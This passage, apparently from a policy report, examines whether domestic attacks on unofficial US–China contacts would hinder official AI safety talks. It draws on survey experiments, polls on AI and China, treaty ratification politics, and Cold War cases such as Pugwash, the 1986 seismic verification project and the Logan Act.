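Mattes and Weeks also suggested, but did not test, that people may lose faith in a foreign dove's offer when they see the dove criticised at home. If so, attacks in Congress could weaken an American offer even if American voters ignored them.

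### Whether voters reward toughness in general

Two other lines of research have produced conflicting findings on how much politicians gain from hawkishness. Friedman (2022) found, in election surveys and a preregistered experiment, that voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, but not with other personal qualities such as compassion. Hawkish candidates had an electoral advantage even after Friedman controlled for how closely voters agreed with the candidates' policies. A president could therefore have reason to avoid talks that most voters support, because holding them might look weak.

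*No Love for Doves?* (2017) points the other way. It reports experiments in which fictional candidates took hawkish or dovish positions on a real threat to the United States, along with survey data from the 2008 and 2012 elections. The results consistently contradicted the popular advice that Democrats should adopt more hawkish stances. Both findings could hold if looking strong helps a candidate but sounding tougher than their own party does not, although neither study settles that. The 2017 results are mildly encouraging for a Democratic president considering AI talks, but the 35-point result from Mattes and Weeks is not, and their experiment is closer to an actual overture.

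### What Americans tell pollsters about AI and China

Polls that ask Americans directly whether they want AI talks with China are hard to find. Most relevant questions in 2026 were about the race with China or the regulation of American companies, and support for either is only indirect evidence of how Americans view negotiation.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans, including people who lean Republican, were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 per cent to 34 per cent).

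In the same survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. The belief that China is ahead could affect support for an AI agreement, because respondents in the Arctic experiments resisted concessions that would have left their country the weaker side. Americans would probably resist an agreement to slow down, but they might not resist one to share accident reports.

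Americans support safety rules much more when the question doesn't mention losing. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, ran on 10 and 11 June. Respondents read that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors" while some officials feared national security risks, and chose which approach the government should favour. Safety review was preferred by 69 per cent and faster development by 19 per cent. Democrats favoured safety review by 74 to 18 and Republicans by 62 to 23.

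Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports an even more lopsided result, with 86 per cent of adults supporting independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development" and 9 per cent opposing them. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll that month in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to stress keeping the lead.

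The contrast suggests that mentioning a rival considerably reduces support for safety measures, but the two polls differed in more than that phrase. A pollster could settle the question cheaply by giving each wording to half the sample.

Hostility to China is also milder than the politics might suggest. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 544 people about other countries between 19 and 23 February. Forty-four per cent called China "not friendly but not enemies" and 23 per cent called it an ally or friendly. At most a third, then, chose "enemies", compared with 41 per cent for Russia. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported another AP-NORC poll in October. About eight in ten adults in that poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under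 human control, while roughly half or slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

A president who presented AI talks as a way to keep the technology under control would thus start with a receptive public, including many Republicans, but would be vulnerable to anyone who could portray the talks as a plan to let China win.

### What doves pay in Congress

Legislators as well as voters can penalize a leader for dealing with an adversary. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) uses a formal model and four treaty histories, rather than a survey, to study what presidents give senators to get arms control treaties approved. It argues that doves can also reach agreements with adversaries, despite the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, but that they have to give senators more than hawks do.

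Senators distrust a dove's treaty for much the same reason that voters distrust a dove's proposal in Cukierman and Tommasi's model. But a hawkish senator who specialises in defense can tell a safe treaty from an unsafe one, and colleagues follow that senator's lead. The president can therefore bargain for the specialist's endorsement, usually by offering military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict. In the model, the endorsement still carries information because the specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty, and the other senators can see what the president conceded.

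Nixon had to concede little at home for the first SALT agreement in 1972. The military chiefs wanted a new submarine and a new bomber, which Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". The Senate approved the accompanying treaty on missile defenses by 88 votes to 2. Jimmy Carter had a harder time with the second SALT agreement. Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 per cent in the defense budget. Carter, who had requested 3 per cent, raised his request to about 4 per cent in December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

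The pattern recurred after the Cold War. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia with no votes against. Barack Obama's New START, which had broadly similar terms, passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, and only after Obama had committed about $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons. The White House had promised much of that money to win over Senator Jon Kyl, but he withdrew his support, and the administration had to find another Republican to endorse the treaty.

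Two pairs of treaties can't isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Carter's treaty was before the Senate during the Iran hostage crisis, and Russia had invaded Georgia before Obama took office, so any president might have had to offer more to get a treaty ratified in those years. Both doves were also Democrats facing Republicans who wanted to deny them a victory. Kreps and colleagues accept that partisanship and genuine hawkishness are practically indistinguishable in such cases. In 2018 they also doubted that Donald Trump could count on a hawk's advantage in talks with North Korea, though Mattes and Weeks thought he might have one.

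Offering hawks policy concessions in return for their support would work badly for AI talks. Moscow does not seem to have objected when American presidents won votes with defense spending. For AI talks, the obvious thing to offer a hawkish senator is tighter export controls on chips, but China wanted those controls lifted at Geneva. A dovish leader who tightened them might gain support at home but cause China to walk out. A first round of talks needs no Senate vote, so the leader would have to concede less, but a committee chair can still hold up budgets and appointments.

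Public opinion gives little protection in fights of this kind. Kreps and colleagues cite a survey, taken shortly before the vote on New START, in which a majority supported the treaty but 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Senators could oppose the treaty without much fear that voters would notice.

The hawk-and-dove experiments also don't show what committee chairs and donors would do. Mattes and Weeks checked whether respondents who resembled political elites in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics reacted differently to the Russian gestures, and mostly they did not. But these respondents did not have to worry about a primary challenger or about keeping a seat on the Armed Services Committee.

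*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) provides the closest evidence on insiders, drawing on interviews with more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and a survey experiment with nearly 500 foreign policy and national security professionals. It found diverse opinions on China, but many of these professionals perceived "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. If advisers tone down their support for talks to protect their careers, a president may underestimate that support, regardless of public opinion.

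### How critics and endorsers move opinion

Elite cues are statements by politicians or experts that people rely on when they know little about an issue. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) found experimentally that these cues strongly affect what a president gains or loses in a confrontation with another state. Party elites do best by acting as their party is expected to when they are in Congress, and against that expectation as president.

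If the same holds for negotiation, which Trager and Vavreck did not study, a Republican senator gains by denouncing contact with China, while a Republican president gains by pursuing it. Republicans could then attack the scientists and open official talks in the same year. Someone who looked only at that sequence might conclude that the attacks were harmless, even though a Democratic president facing them would have given up on talks.

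Trager and Vavreck also found that a concession from the foreign state raises a president's approval more than other outcomes do. Unofficial participants could therefore help a president by telling officials, before the talks, which concession the rival is ready to make.

*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports a large experiment, designed with China's rise in mind, on how Americans respond to partisan messages about a foreign threat. The threat neither united Democrats and Republicans nor clearly drove them further apart. Critics of talks may therefore have less power over the public than their prominence suggests, but this result is about party divisions. A warning about China could still lower support for talks equally among voters of both parties.

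Extrapolating from any of these findings to AI is risky. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) compared several international issues and found that the effect of elite messages varies by issue, which a single-issue experiment cannot show. Opinion on AI talks may be easier to change than opinion on troop withdrawals, because few people have formed a view, or harder, because many already fear the technology.

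### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments includes a meeting between the rival and a private citizen, such as a scientist or a retired general. No published experiment seems to test Track II directly, though one would not be difficult to design.

Every respondent would read that American scientists have been meeting Chinese colleagues to discuss AI accidents, and that the president is considering official talks on the same subject. Half would also read that a senator has called the scientists disloyal and opened an investigation. A separately chosen half would read that officials have used the scientists' work to prepare an agenda. All respondents would then say whether the president should go ahead with the talks.

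If the senator's attack lowered support for the official talks, the obstruction claim would hold, at least for public opinion. If it lowered support less among people who had read about the agenda, the preparation claim would hold too. But the attack could easily lower support more among those people, because telling voters that officials relied on the scientists also ties the officials to people whom a senator has just denounced. Another group should read about an attack on the official talks themselves, to show whether criticism of private citizens has any effect that ordinary criticism of the president would not.

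The sample would have to be large. With support near 50 per cent, a researcher needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point drop. To detect whether preparation offsets a drop of that size, the researcher needs about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or some 12,500 in all, roughly ten times the sample that read about President Richards. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

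Congressional staff would be the most valuable respondents, and Cerny and Truex's sample suggests that researchers can survey hundreds of such professionals. The experiment could also run in China, where Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested how perceptions of American polarisation affect public attitudes to Chinese foreign policy. Chinese respondents could read about an American offer of AI talks, and some could also read that Congress was investigating the scientists who had prepared it. All of them would then say whether they expected Washington to keep its word.

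## Archives: congressional investigations of Cold War exchanges

During the Cold War, congressional committees investigated scholars and scientists for their contacts with communist countries. Historians can now read the committees' reports, White House files and some Soviet records, and see what happened to official talks afterwards.

Three contacts left especially good records. The Institute of Pacific Relations was a research network with Soviet and Chinese members. The Pugwash conferences brought nuclear scientists together from 1957. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismometers around each country's nuclear test site. Hostility to the seismic project came mainly from the Reagan administration, and many members of Congress sided with the scientists.

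| Contact | Main attacks | Official talks on the subject | What became of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Pacific Relations | 1951–52 | US and Chinese ambassadors, from August 1955 | Narrow agenda, long interruptions, no meetings after early 1970 |
| Pugwash conferences | 1960–64 | Test ban talks, from October 1958 | Deadlock, then a partial treaty in 1963 |
| Seismic project | 1986–87 | Expert talks from mid-1986, formal negotiations from November 1987 | A joint experiment in 1988 and two treaties in force in 1990 |

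These dates weaken the strongest version of the obstruction claim, because official talks were either already under way when the attacks came or began within about four years. The attacks may still have delayed the talks, narrowed them or made them less productive.

### The Institute of Pacific Relations and the opening to China

Academics, businessmen and YMCA leaders founded the Institute of Pacific Relations in Honolulu in 1925. Each member country had its own council, and the councils met every few years to discuss the region's problems. Government officials attended the wartime meetings, which would now count as Track 1.5. Owen Lattimore, an American expert on Mongolia and China, edited the institute's journal, *Pacific Affairs*, from 1934 to 1941.

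After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, many American politicians wanted someone at home to blame. In 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy accused Owen Lattimore, a China scholar who had edited the journal of the Institute of Pacific Relations, of being a top Soviet spy. A Senate committee cleared him, but Senator Pat McCarran, who chaired the new Internal Security Subcommittee, investigated the accusations again. His investigators seized the institute's old files from a barn in Massachusetts, and the subcommittee heard 66 witnesses over the following year and a half.

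Arnold & Porter's *Fighting Joe McCarthy* (1996) recounts that the subcommittee's report of July 1952 called Lattimore a "conscious articulate instrument of Soviet conspiracy". It accused him of engineering a change in American policy towards the Chinese Communists and then lying about it. (The law firm defended Lattimore. One of its founders, Thurman Arnold, thought the senators had asked their questions "for the purpose of entrapment".)

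The evidence fell far short of supporting the charge. According to Time magazine's summary of the testimony, only one witness, the former Communist Louis Budenz, definitely called Lattimore a Communist. A former Soviet intelligence officer testified that his superiors had described Lattimore as one of "our men". McCarran's staff did have some grounds for suspecting the institute itself. Frederick Vanderbilt Field, who ran its American council in the late 1930s, was a Communist, and Lattimore had written indulgently about Stalin's show trials. But this did not show that the institute had changed American policy, let alone the outcome of the Chinese civil war.

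The case took up five years of Lattimore's life. A grand jury indicted him for perjury in 1952, and a federal judge twice threw out the main counts. Gale's *FBI File on Owen Lattimore* records that the Justice Department dropped all the charges in 1955. Johns Hopkins University closed the school he had directed, and he eventually moved to England. Foundations stopped supporting the institute, and the tax authorities withdrew its exemption. The institute won the exemption back in court but dissolved in 1960.

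The State Department also lost several of its best China specialists. The best known, John Service, had reported from the Communists' wartime headquarters. The Truman Library holds his formal request, made in March 1951, that the Secretary of State remove his name from the promotion list. The department dismissed him that December, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the dismissal broke the department's own rules. John Carter Vincent had to retire in 1953, and John Paton Davies lost his job in 1954.

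These men, however, had dealt with Chinese Communists as part of their official jobs. Service's troubles had begun in 1945, when the FBI arrested him for passing reports to a magazine. The dismissals show what could happen to Americans who took an unwelcome view of China, but they are only weak evidence about unofficial contact.

A common view is that this purge delayed the opening to China by many years. Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection of studies of Pugwash, offers some documentary support. The historian Paul Rubinson cites a 1965 memo in which a State Department China specialist feared a McCarthy-style reaction if the United States did not stand up to communism in South Vietnam. President Johnson said he would be "destroyed" if Senator Thomas Dodd, by then the leading figure on McCarran's old subcommittee, accused him of being soft on communism.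 Both men were talking about Vietnam, but a president with that fear was unlikely to attempt anything as bold as visiting Beijing.

The chilling effect also made private citizens cautious. In July 1966, fourteen years after McCarran's report, a colleague proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists to the physicist Bernard Feld, who led the American Pugwash group. Rubinson found that Feld thought the idea "extremely interesting" but was pessimistic because he expected the government to oppose it and foundations to refuse to fund it.

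But the delay had larger causes. Chinese and American troops had been fighting in Korea since late 1950, months before McCarran's hearings opened, and the United States was committed to defending the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. The purge also did not stop American officials from talking to their Chinese counterparts. Chinese officers took part in the Korean armistice negotiations, which opened in the same month as the hearings. In August 1955, American and Chinese ambassadors began meeting in Geneva while John Foster Dulles, who had pushed out Vincent and Davies, was Secretary of State. Within six weeks, the ambassadors agreed that each country would let the other's civilians go home.

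Those ambassadors held more than 130 meetings, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw, and agreed on almost nothing else. The purge may have contributed to this. In 1956, Beijing offered to admit American journalists, and Dulles refused to let them go. A Secretary of State with experienced China specialists around him and less fear of Congress might have accepted, but Dulles was a committed anti-communist and might have refused anyway.

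By the 1960s, the Chinese government was also much less willing to engage. Gordon Barrett, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse, describes how Chinese scientists stayed away from Pugwash for 25 years after 1960, even though its organisers kept trying to reach them, at one point through Ghana. American politics cannot explain that absence. China began to need the United States only after its quarrel with Moscow led to fighting on the Soviet border in 1969, and Henry Kissinger was in Beijing two years later. The purge is therefore unlikely to have postponed a meeting of leaders by decades. It more likely kept the talks of the 1950s narrow.

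Private work on China had meanwhile restarted in a form that was easier to defend. In March 1966, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held televised hearings at which the scholar Doak Barnett called for containing China without isolating it. Three months later, scholars, business leaders and Quakers founded the National Committee on United States–China Relations. The founders knew what had happened to the Institute of Pacific Relations. Their committee took no positions on policy and recruited people who disagreed about China. Its first chairman, Robert Scalapino, was difficult to portray as a dupe of Beijing because he publicly defended the war in Vietnam.

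The National Committee educated the public at home, a kind of preparation that Montville thought organisers neglect. It is uncertain how much this helped Nixon. He arranged Kissinger's trip through Pakistan and hid it from most of his own government, so he did not rely on the committee's work to start the talks. He also had expertise available, because Kissinger took along John Holdridge, a Foreign Service officer who spoke Chinese. The committee's most visible contribution came later, when it helped host the Chinese table tennis team's American tour in April 1972.

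Nixon's past probably helped him more. He had made his name in the 1940s by investigating Communists, so few people could plausibly make the accusations against him that had ended the careers of Service and Davies. The opening to China also lasted, with the two governments setting up liaison offices in 1973 and establishing full diplomatic relations in 1979.

### Pugwash and the Internal Security Subcommittee

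After McCarran died, his subcommittee turned its attention to nuclear scientists. In June 1960, it ordered the chemist Linus Pauling, who attended several Pugwash conferences, to name the people who had helped him collect signatures against nuclear tests. Pauling refused. In May 1961, the subcommittee published a 139-page staff analysis of the conferences, and the Federation of American Scientists reprinted its fifteen conclusions in its newsletter.

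The staff argued that the conferences were an unequal contest. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose its delegates under Communist Party discipline, and they had far more political and diplomatic experience than the Americans, who came as individuals. The staff said that the Soviet side used the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy and put pressure on Washington, and that the Americans had "no clear understanding" of how international communism worked in science. The staff also objected to the secrecy of the proceedings and to Cyrus Eaton, the pro-Soviet industrialist who had paid for the first conference at his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

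Soviet archives have since shown that much of this was true. Fabian Lüscher, who studied them for a chapter in Kraft and Sachse, found that the party's leadership approved the delegates to the first conference in 1957. One of them, officially a translator, monitored the meeting for the KGB. For a conference in Canada the next year, the delegates carried twelve pages of instructions, including how to use the launch of Sputnik to argue for a test ban. Later instructions were to get their colleagues to condemn American intervention in the Middle East, and to rebut Western objections that a test ban would be hard to verify. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who usually led the delegation, recommended holding the 1960 conference in Moscow partly because it would be "politically advantageous for us".

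Dodd's staff had none of these documents. According to Rubinson, they relied on favourable articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. They were right about who controlled the Soviet scientists, but the Soviet records do not support their assumption that the Americans were being fooled. The Soviet delegates' report on the Moscow conference complained of American arguments and accusations from the start, and singled out the biochemist Paul Doty for provoking disputes. The delegates had some reason to exaggerate, since they needed to show that they had defended the party line. Even so, they could more easily have claimed success by reporting that the Americans were compliant.

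Soviet control also benefited the Americans, because Topchiev could take their ideas directly to the Soviet leadership. In 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a private meeting of ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists on disarmament. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme took the proposal to Nikita Khrushchev in June, and Lüscher found that the party leadership approved it the same month. The meeting did not take place until December 1960, in Moscow, straight after the conference. Topchiev also forwarded a paper by Szilard defending mutual deterrence, an idea Moscow officially rejected, but he advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet press.

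The Moscow conference opened less than three weeks after John F. Kennedy won the presidential election, and at least two of the Americans there soon joined his administration, Walt Rostow as deputy national security adviser and Jerome Wiesner as science adviser. Wiesner went straight to the State Department on his return and reported that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. Rubinson quotes a 1987 letter in which Wiesner called his Soviet contacts "very important to me" in pursuing the ban as Kennedy's adviser.

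That is a participant's judgement, made 24 years after the treaty. But Wiesner did take what he had heard into government, which is the step the preparation claim depends on. He did so despite the staff analysis, which Rubinson thinks had no immediate effect on the American group. Dodd's charges did not keep Pugwash scientists out of the Kennedy White House.

Senators used the Pugwash link against the test ban in the 1963 hearings. Conservatives revived Dodd's charges and accused the Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was planning more tests. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, nine months after the conference. However, the scientists may not have known what their leaders intended.

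The attack was one more example in a broader argument that Moscow would cheat. It was not very effective, because the treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States could largely detect without inspectors. Secretary of State Dean Rusk could tell the senators that the treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds.

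Dodd was one of the 80 senators who voted for the treaty, while James Eastland, the subcommittee's formal chairman, voted against it. In May 1963, Dodd and Hubert Humphrey had introduced a resolution calling for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, and more than thirty other senators had joined them. So the politician most closely associated with attacking the scientists helped build support for the kind of agreement they wanted. This was consistent with his distrust of Soviet promises, because the treaty depended on them less than a ban on underground tests would have. His record also gave other senators reason to take his endorsement seriously.

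The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee returned to the subject in 1964, a year after the vote, with *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*. The library summary describes it as a review of "attempts by Soviet Union to influence the conferences' efforts for world disarmament". By then, the critics were having more effect on the White House.

In September 1964, Doty and Wiesner cabled from a conference in Czechoslovakia to ask President Johnson for a message of greeting. Kennedy had sent greetings before, and Johnson had done so earlier that year. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused and told them that Pugwash could do without the "banality" of another official blessing. Rubinson found a handwritten note in the Johnson archives in which a State Department official had warned Bundy that a message might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of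 Pugwashery".

This note is close to the best kind of evidence for the obstruction claim, but Johnson was avoiding a greeting to a conference, not a negotiation. He also kept his distance because he disliked scientists advising him on foreign policy and because many of them opposed the Vietnam War. Even after he won the election by a landslide, he sent no message to later conferences.

The State Department also became less supportive. The Czechoslovak conference had criticised an American plan for a multinational nuclear force in NATO, and Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador who handled Soviet affairs, told Feld that this made officials "extremely dubious about the usefulness of the entire exercise". At the next meeting, in Venice, Feld took a more pro-government line than usual because he believed Washington was treating the meeting as a test, but Thompson complained about the Venice statements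 too.

Feld's group could not satisfy its American critics without losing credibility elsewhere. European colleagues suspected that the CIA was influencing the Americans. After newspapers revealed in 1967 that the agency had secretly funded many private organisations, Feld worried more about accusations of CIA influence than about accusations of communism. Rubinson concludes that the group gave up political influence to keep its independence.

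The American group stopped taking funds from Eaton in the early 1960s to reduce the political embarrassment he caused them. In June 1963, Feld wrote that they had "practically no funds at hand". They approached about thirty foundations, and at least fifteen turned them down. Backlash was only part of the reason for the shortage, since Feld also found that former supporters were giving their money to the civil rights movement.

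None of this seems to have slowed official arms control. The governments had opened test ban talks in October 1958, more than two years before the staff analysis. The 1963 treaty was narrower than the scientists had hoped because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In 1968 Johnson, who would not send Pugwash a greeting, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to begin talks on strategic weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed those talks by more than a year, longer than any delay historians have traced to Dodd. As governments talked more, they had less use for scientists as go-betweens. Feld said in 1981 that Pugwash had seemed "less and less interesting" during détente because there were so many other channels.

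### The seismic project of 1986

In the summer of 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan administration officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be secretly conducting small ones. That October, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in Copenhagen. Velikhov already knew about the accusation, as von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). An obvious way to answer it was to let foreigners monitor whether the Soviets were testing.

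In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow that the two organisations set up and jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. American officials said nobody could verify a test ban, while Soviet officials said they would accept verification. Cochran called the plan "an effective way to call the bluff of both parties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

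In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), a talk on receiving a physics prize for the project, Cochran describes raising about $1 million in three weeks and getting an American export licence in just over a week. The first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

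Getting Soviet seismologists into the United States was harder. The administration first delayed their visas until after they were due to leave, then attached conditions. They could visit the proposed American sites only if they went to the Nevada test site, watched a nuclear explosion and saw a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method for measuring a test's size, which used the speed of the shock wave in the rock close to the blast. The Soviets declined. The government then limited their stay to seven days, and the two teams chose sites in Nevada and California from slides, rock samples and maps in a laboratory near San Diego.

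The administration was defending its own official proposal. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and Reagan wanted better verification first. In April 1986, before the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed anything, he had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in Nevada. If Moscow could look cooperative by admitting a private group, it had less reason to accept Reagan's invitation. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) objected that the administration was using visas to force its own agenda on the Soviets. The government was evidently divided, since the same report mentions public criticism from Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, but also "quiet encouragement and assistance from within the Executive Branch".

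Critics could also point to Soviet control of what the Americans learned. The Heritage Foundation's *Eight Steps for Fairer U.S.-Soviet People-to-People Exchanges* warned that the Kremlin could shape what visitors discovered if they met only authorised people. The seismic project lent some support to this complaint. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on turning the stations off during its tests. A military official would fly in to seal the instruments, and restarting them took so long that the stations were off about half the time.

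Cochran replied that the stations existed to detect secret tests, and that the Soviet government now had to tell the NRDC in advance about every test it planned. His answer is reasonable if the stations ran most of the time. But the arrangement also prevented the Americans from recording the signals that would have provided the most direct measurements of Soviet tests.

They still found a way to learn about Soviet tests. The rock deep beneath the Kazakh site absorbs less seismic energy than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced stronger readings on distant instruments than an American one of the same size. Analysts who corrected too little for this difference overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The error can be large because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive yield, which is typical, missing a correction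 of 0.2 magnitude units multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then be estimated at about 277 kilotons.

The Kazakh stations could help correct this by recording American tests, whose size the US government knew. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Moscow keeping to the limit, which the administration had accused it of breaking.

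On 8 August 1986, less than a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted, without waiting for the data, to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The House had never before adopted a binding halt to testing. The NRDC says that influential moderates, including Les Aspin, saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. In the *Christopher Paine Oral History*, a congressional aide who worked on the bill stresses a different cause. He had made the restraint reciprocal so that opponents could not call it unilateral disarmament, and the result was "an absolute shock to the system". Both explanations are plausible, though both come from people who wanted credit for the vote.

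The House dropped the cut-off in October, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. In return, Reagan promised to seek ratification of the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and to negotiate further limits once he was satisfied with verification. This is the clearest connection between the private project and official talks. Velikhov's decision to admit the Americans had influenced some votes in the House, which then had the cut-off to trade with the president.

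The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted in the summer of 1986 that, shortly after Moscow approved the private team, the two governments had also agreed in principle to discuss verification. Formal negotiations opened in November 1987. The following month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, the two sides agreed to test their methods on each other's territory, with a choice between CORRTEX and seismic monitoring in future. The official plan thus included both CORRTEX, which Reagan had been promoting, and the seismic monitoring that the NRDC had been demonstrating.

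The Secretary of State and the Soviet foreign minister signed the agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment on 30 May 1988. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes how each country set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, in August and September, while teams from both countries measured it with their own equipment. American government scientists were working on the Soviet test site two years after the NRDC's seismologists had set up 200 kilometres from it.

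Some scholars give the private scientists much of the credit. The Russian historians Amramina and Pilipenko write that the project got the stalled talks moving. An article in Physics Today compares independent scientists to scouts who map technical territory so that government experts can secure it quickly later. Roald Sagdeev, who led the Soviet space research institute, and Cochran are more cautious in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, saying that policy usually changes only after long struggles by coalitions. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *The paradox of state strength* (2009), finds that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing. The project may therefore have changed what Moscow would allow more than what Washington wanted.

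The official talks did not produce the test ban the scientists wanted. Reagan's officials found it much easier to accept an agenda limited to verifying existing treaties. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring to keep testing. The talks did produce new verification rules and change American attitudes to Soviet compliance, and the Senate approved both treaties without opposition in 1990.

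Nobody involved seems to have suffered as Lattimore did. The visa conditions delayed the Nevada stations, but Cochran won an award and the NRDC kept its funding. That money came from private donors, whom the administration could not easily pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* reported that by April 1988 the two teams were preparing to monitor chemical explosions together around the Nevada test site.

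Cochran and Velikhov tried the same approach again in July 1989, when they took radiation detectors aboard a Soviet cruiser near Yalta to show that inspectors could confirm whether a ship carried a nuclear warhead. This time they were promoting inspections that Washington did not want. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* explains that the United States had a significant advantage in nuclear-armed cruise missiles and that the Reagan administration had opposed monitoring them. The superpowers left sea-based cruise missiles out of their 1991 treaty on strategic weapons and settled for declarations without inspections.

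## Legal bans and cancelled programmes: what happened to official contact afterwards

Some attacks on contact with a rival state have ended in a law or a cancelled programme. These cases are easier to study than a hostile speech, because a ban has a date and one can look at official contact on either side of it. Four cases allow a comparison:

- the Logan Act of 1799, an American law against private diplomacy
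- the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, which ended in 1999
- the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which restricts NASA's dealings with China
- Israel's ban on meeting the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which lasted from 1986 to 1993

The Logan Act and the Israeli ban targeted private citizens. The laboratory scientists and NASA staff worked for the US government or under its supervision, so their cases are less direct evidence about Track II.

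### The Logan Act

In 1798, during an undeclared naval war between the United States and France, a Pennsylvania doctor named George Logan sailed to France to try to make peace. He carried a letter of introduction from Thomas Jefferson, who was both vice president and leader of the opposition, and came home saying that the French wanted a settlement. President John Adams suspected that Logan had really gone to help Jefferson's party by encouraging the French to wait for a friendlier government after the next election. Congress responded by passing the Logan Act, which Adams signed on 30 January 1799.

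According to *The Logan Act* (2020), a Justice Department legal opinion written for the Attorney General, a prosecutor would have to prove that a US citizen communicated with a foreign government or its agent "without authority of the United States". The citizen must also have intended to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States, or to defeat American measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

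Read literally, the law could cover much of Track II. An American scientist who urges a Chinese official to accept some limit on AI weapons is trying to influence a foreign government, quite possibly on a matter in dispute. The scientist's best protection is the phrase about authority, which the Justice Department reads to mean that the executive branch can give a private citizen permission without a formal appointment. Participants' protection can therefore depend on whether the president likes the dialogue.

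The legal risk has so far been slight, with two indictments and no convictions. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, for a newspaper article that favoured an independent western United States allied with France. In 1852 another grand jury indicted Jonas Levy, who had written to Mexico's president urging him to reject a railway treaty that threatened Levy's own railway plans. Prosecutors dropped that case because the president would not hand over the letter.

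Doubts about the law's constitutionality probably explain some of this restraint. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) notes that the Act restricts speech based on its content, and that a federal court in 1964 thought the words "defeat" and "measures" were too vague, though it did not rule on the question. The Justice Department supported repeal in 1978, but in a 2020 opinion it called the Act constitutional and enforceable.

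The US government has occasionally enforced the Logan Act without going to court. In 1917 the State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, and warned that going would break the act.

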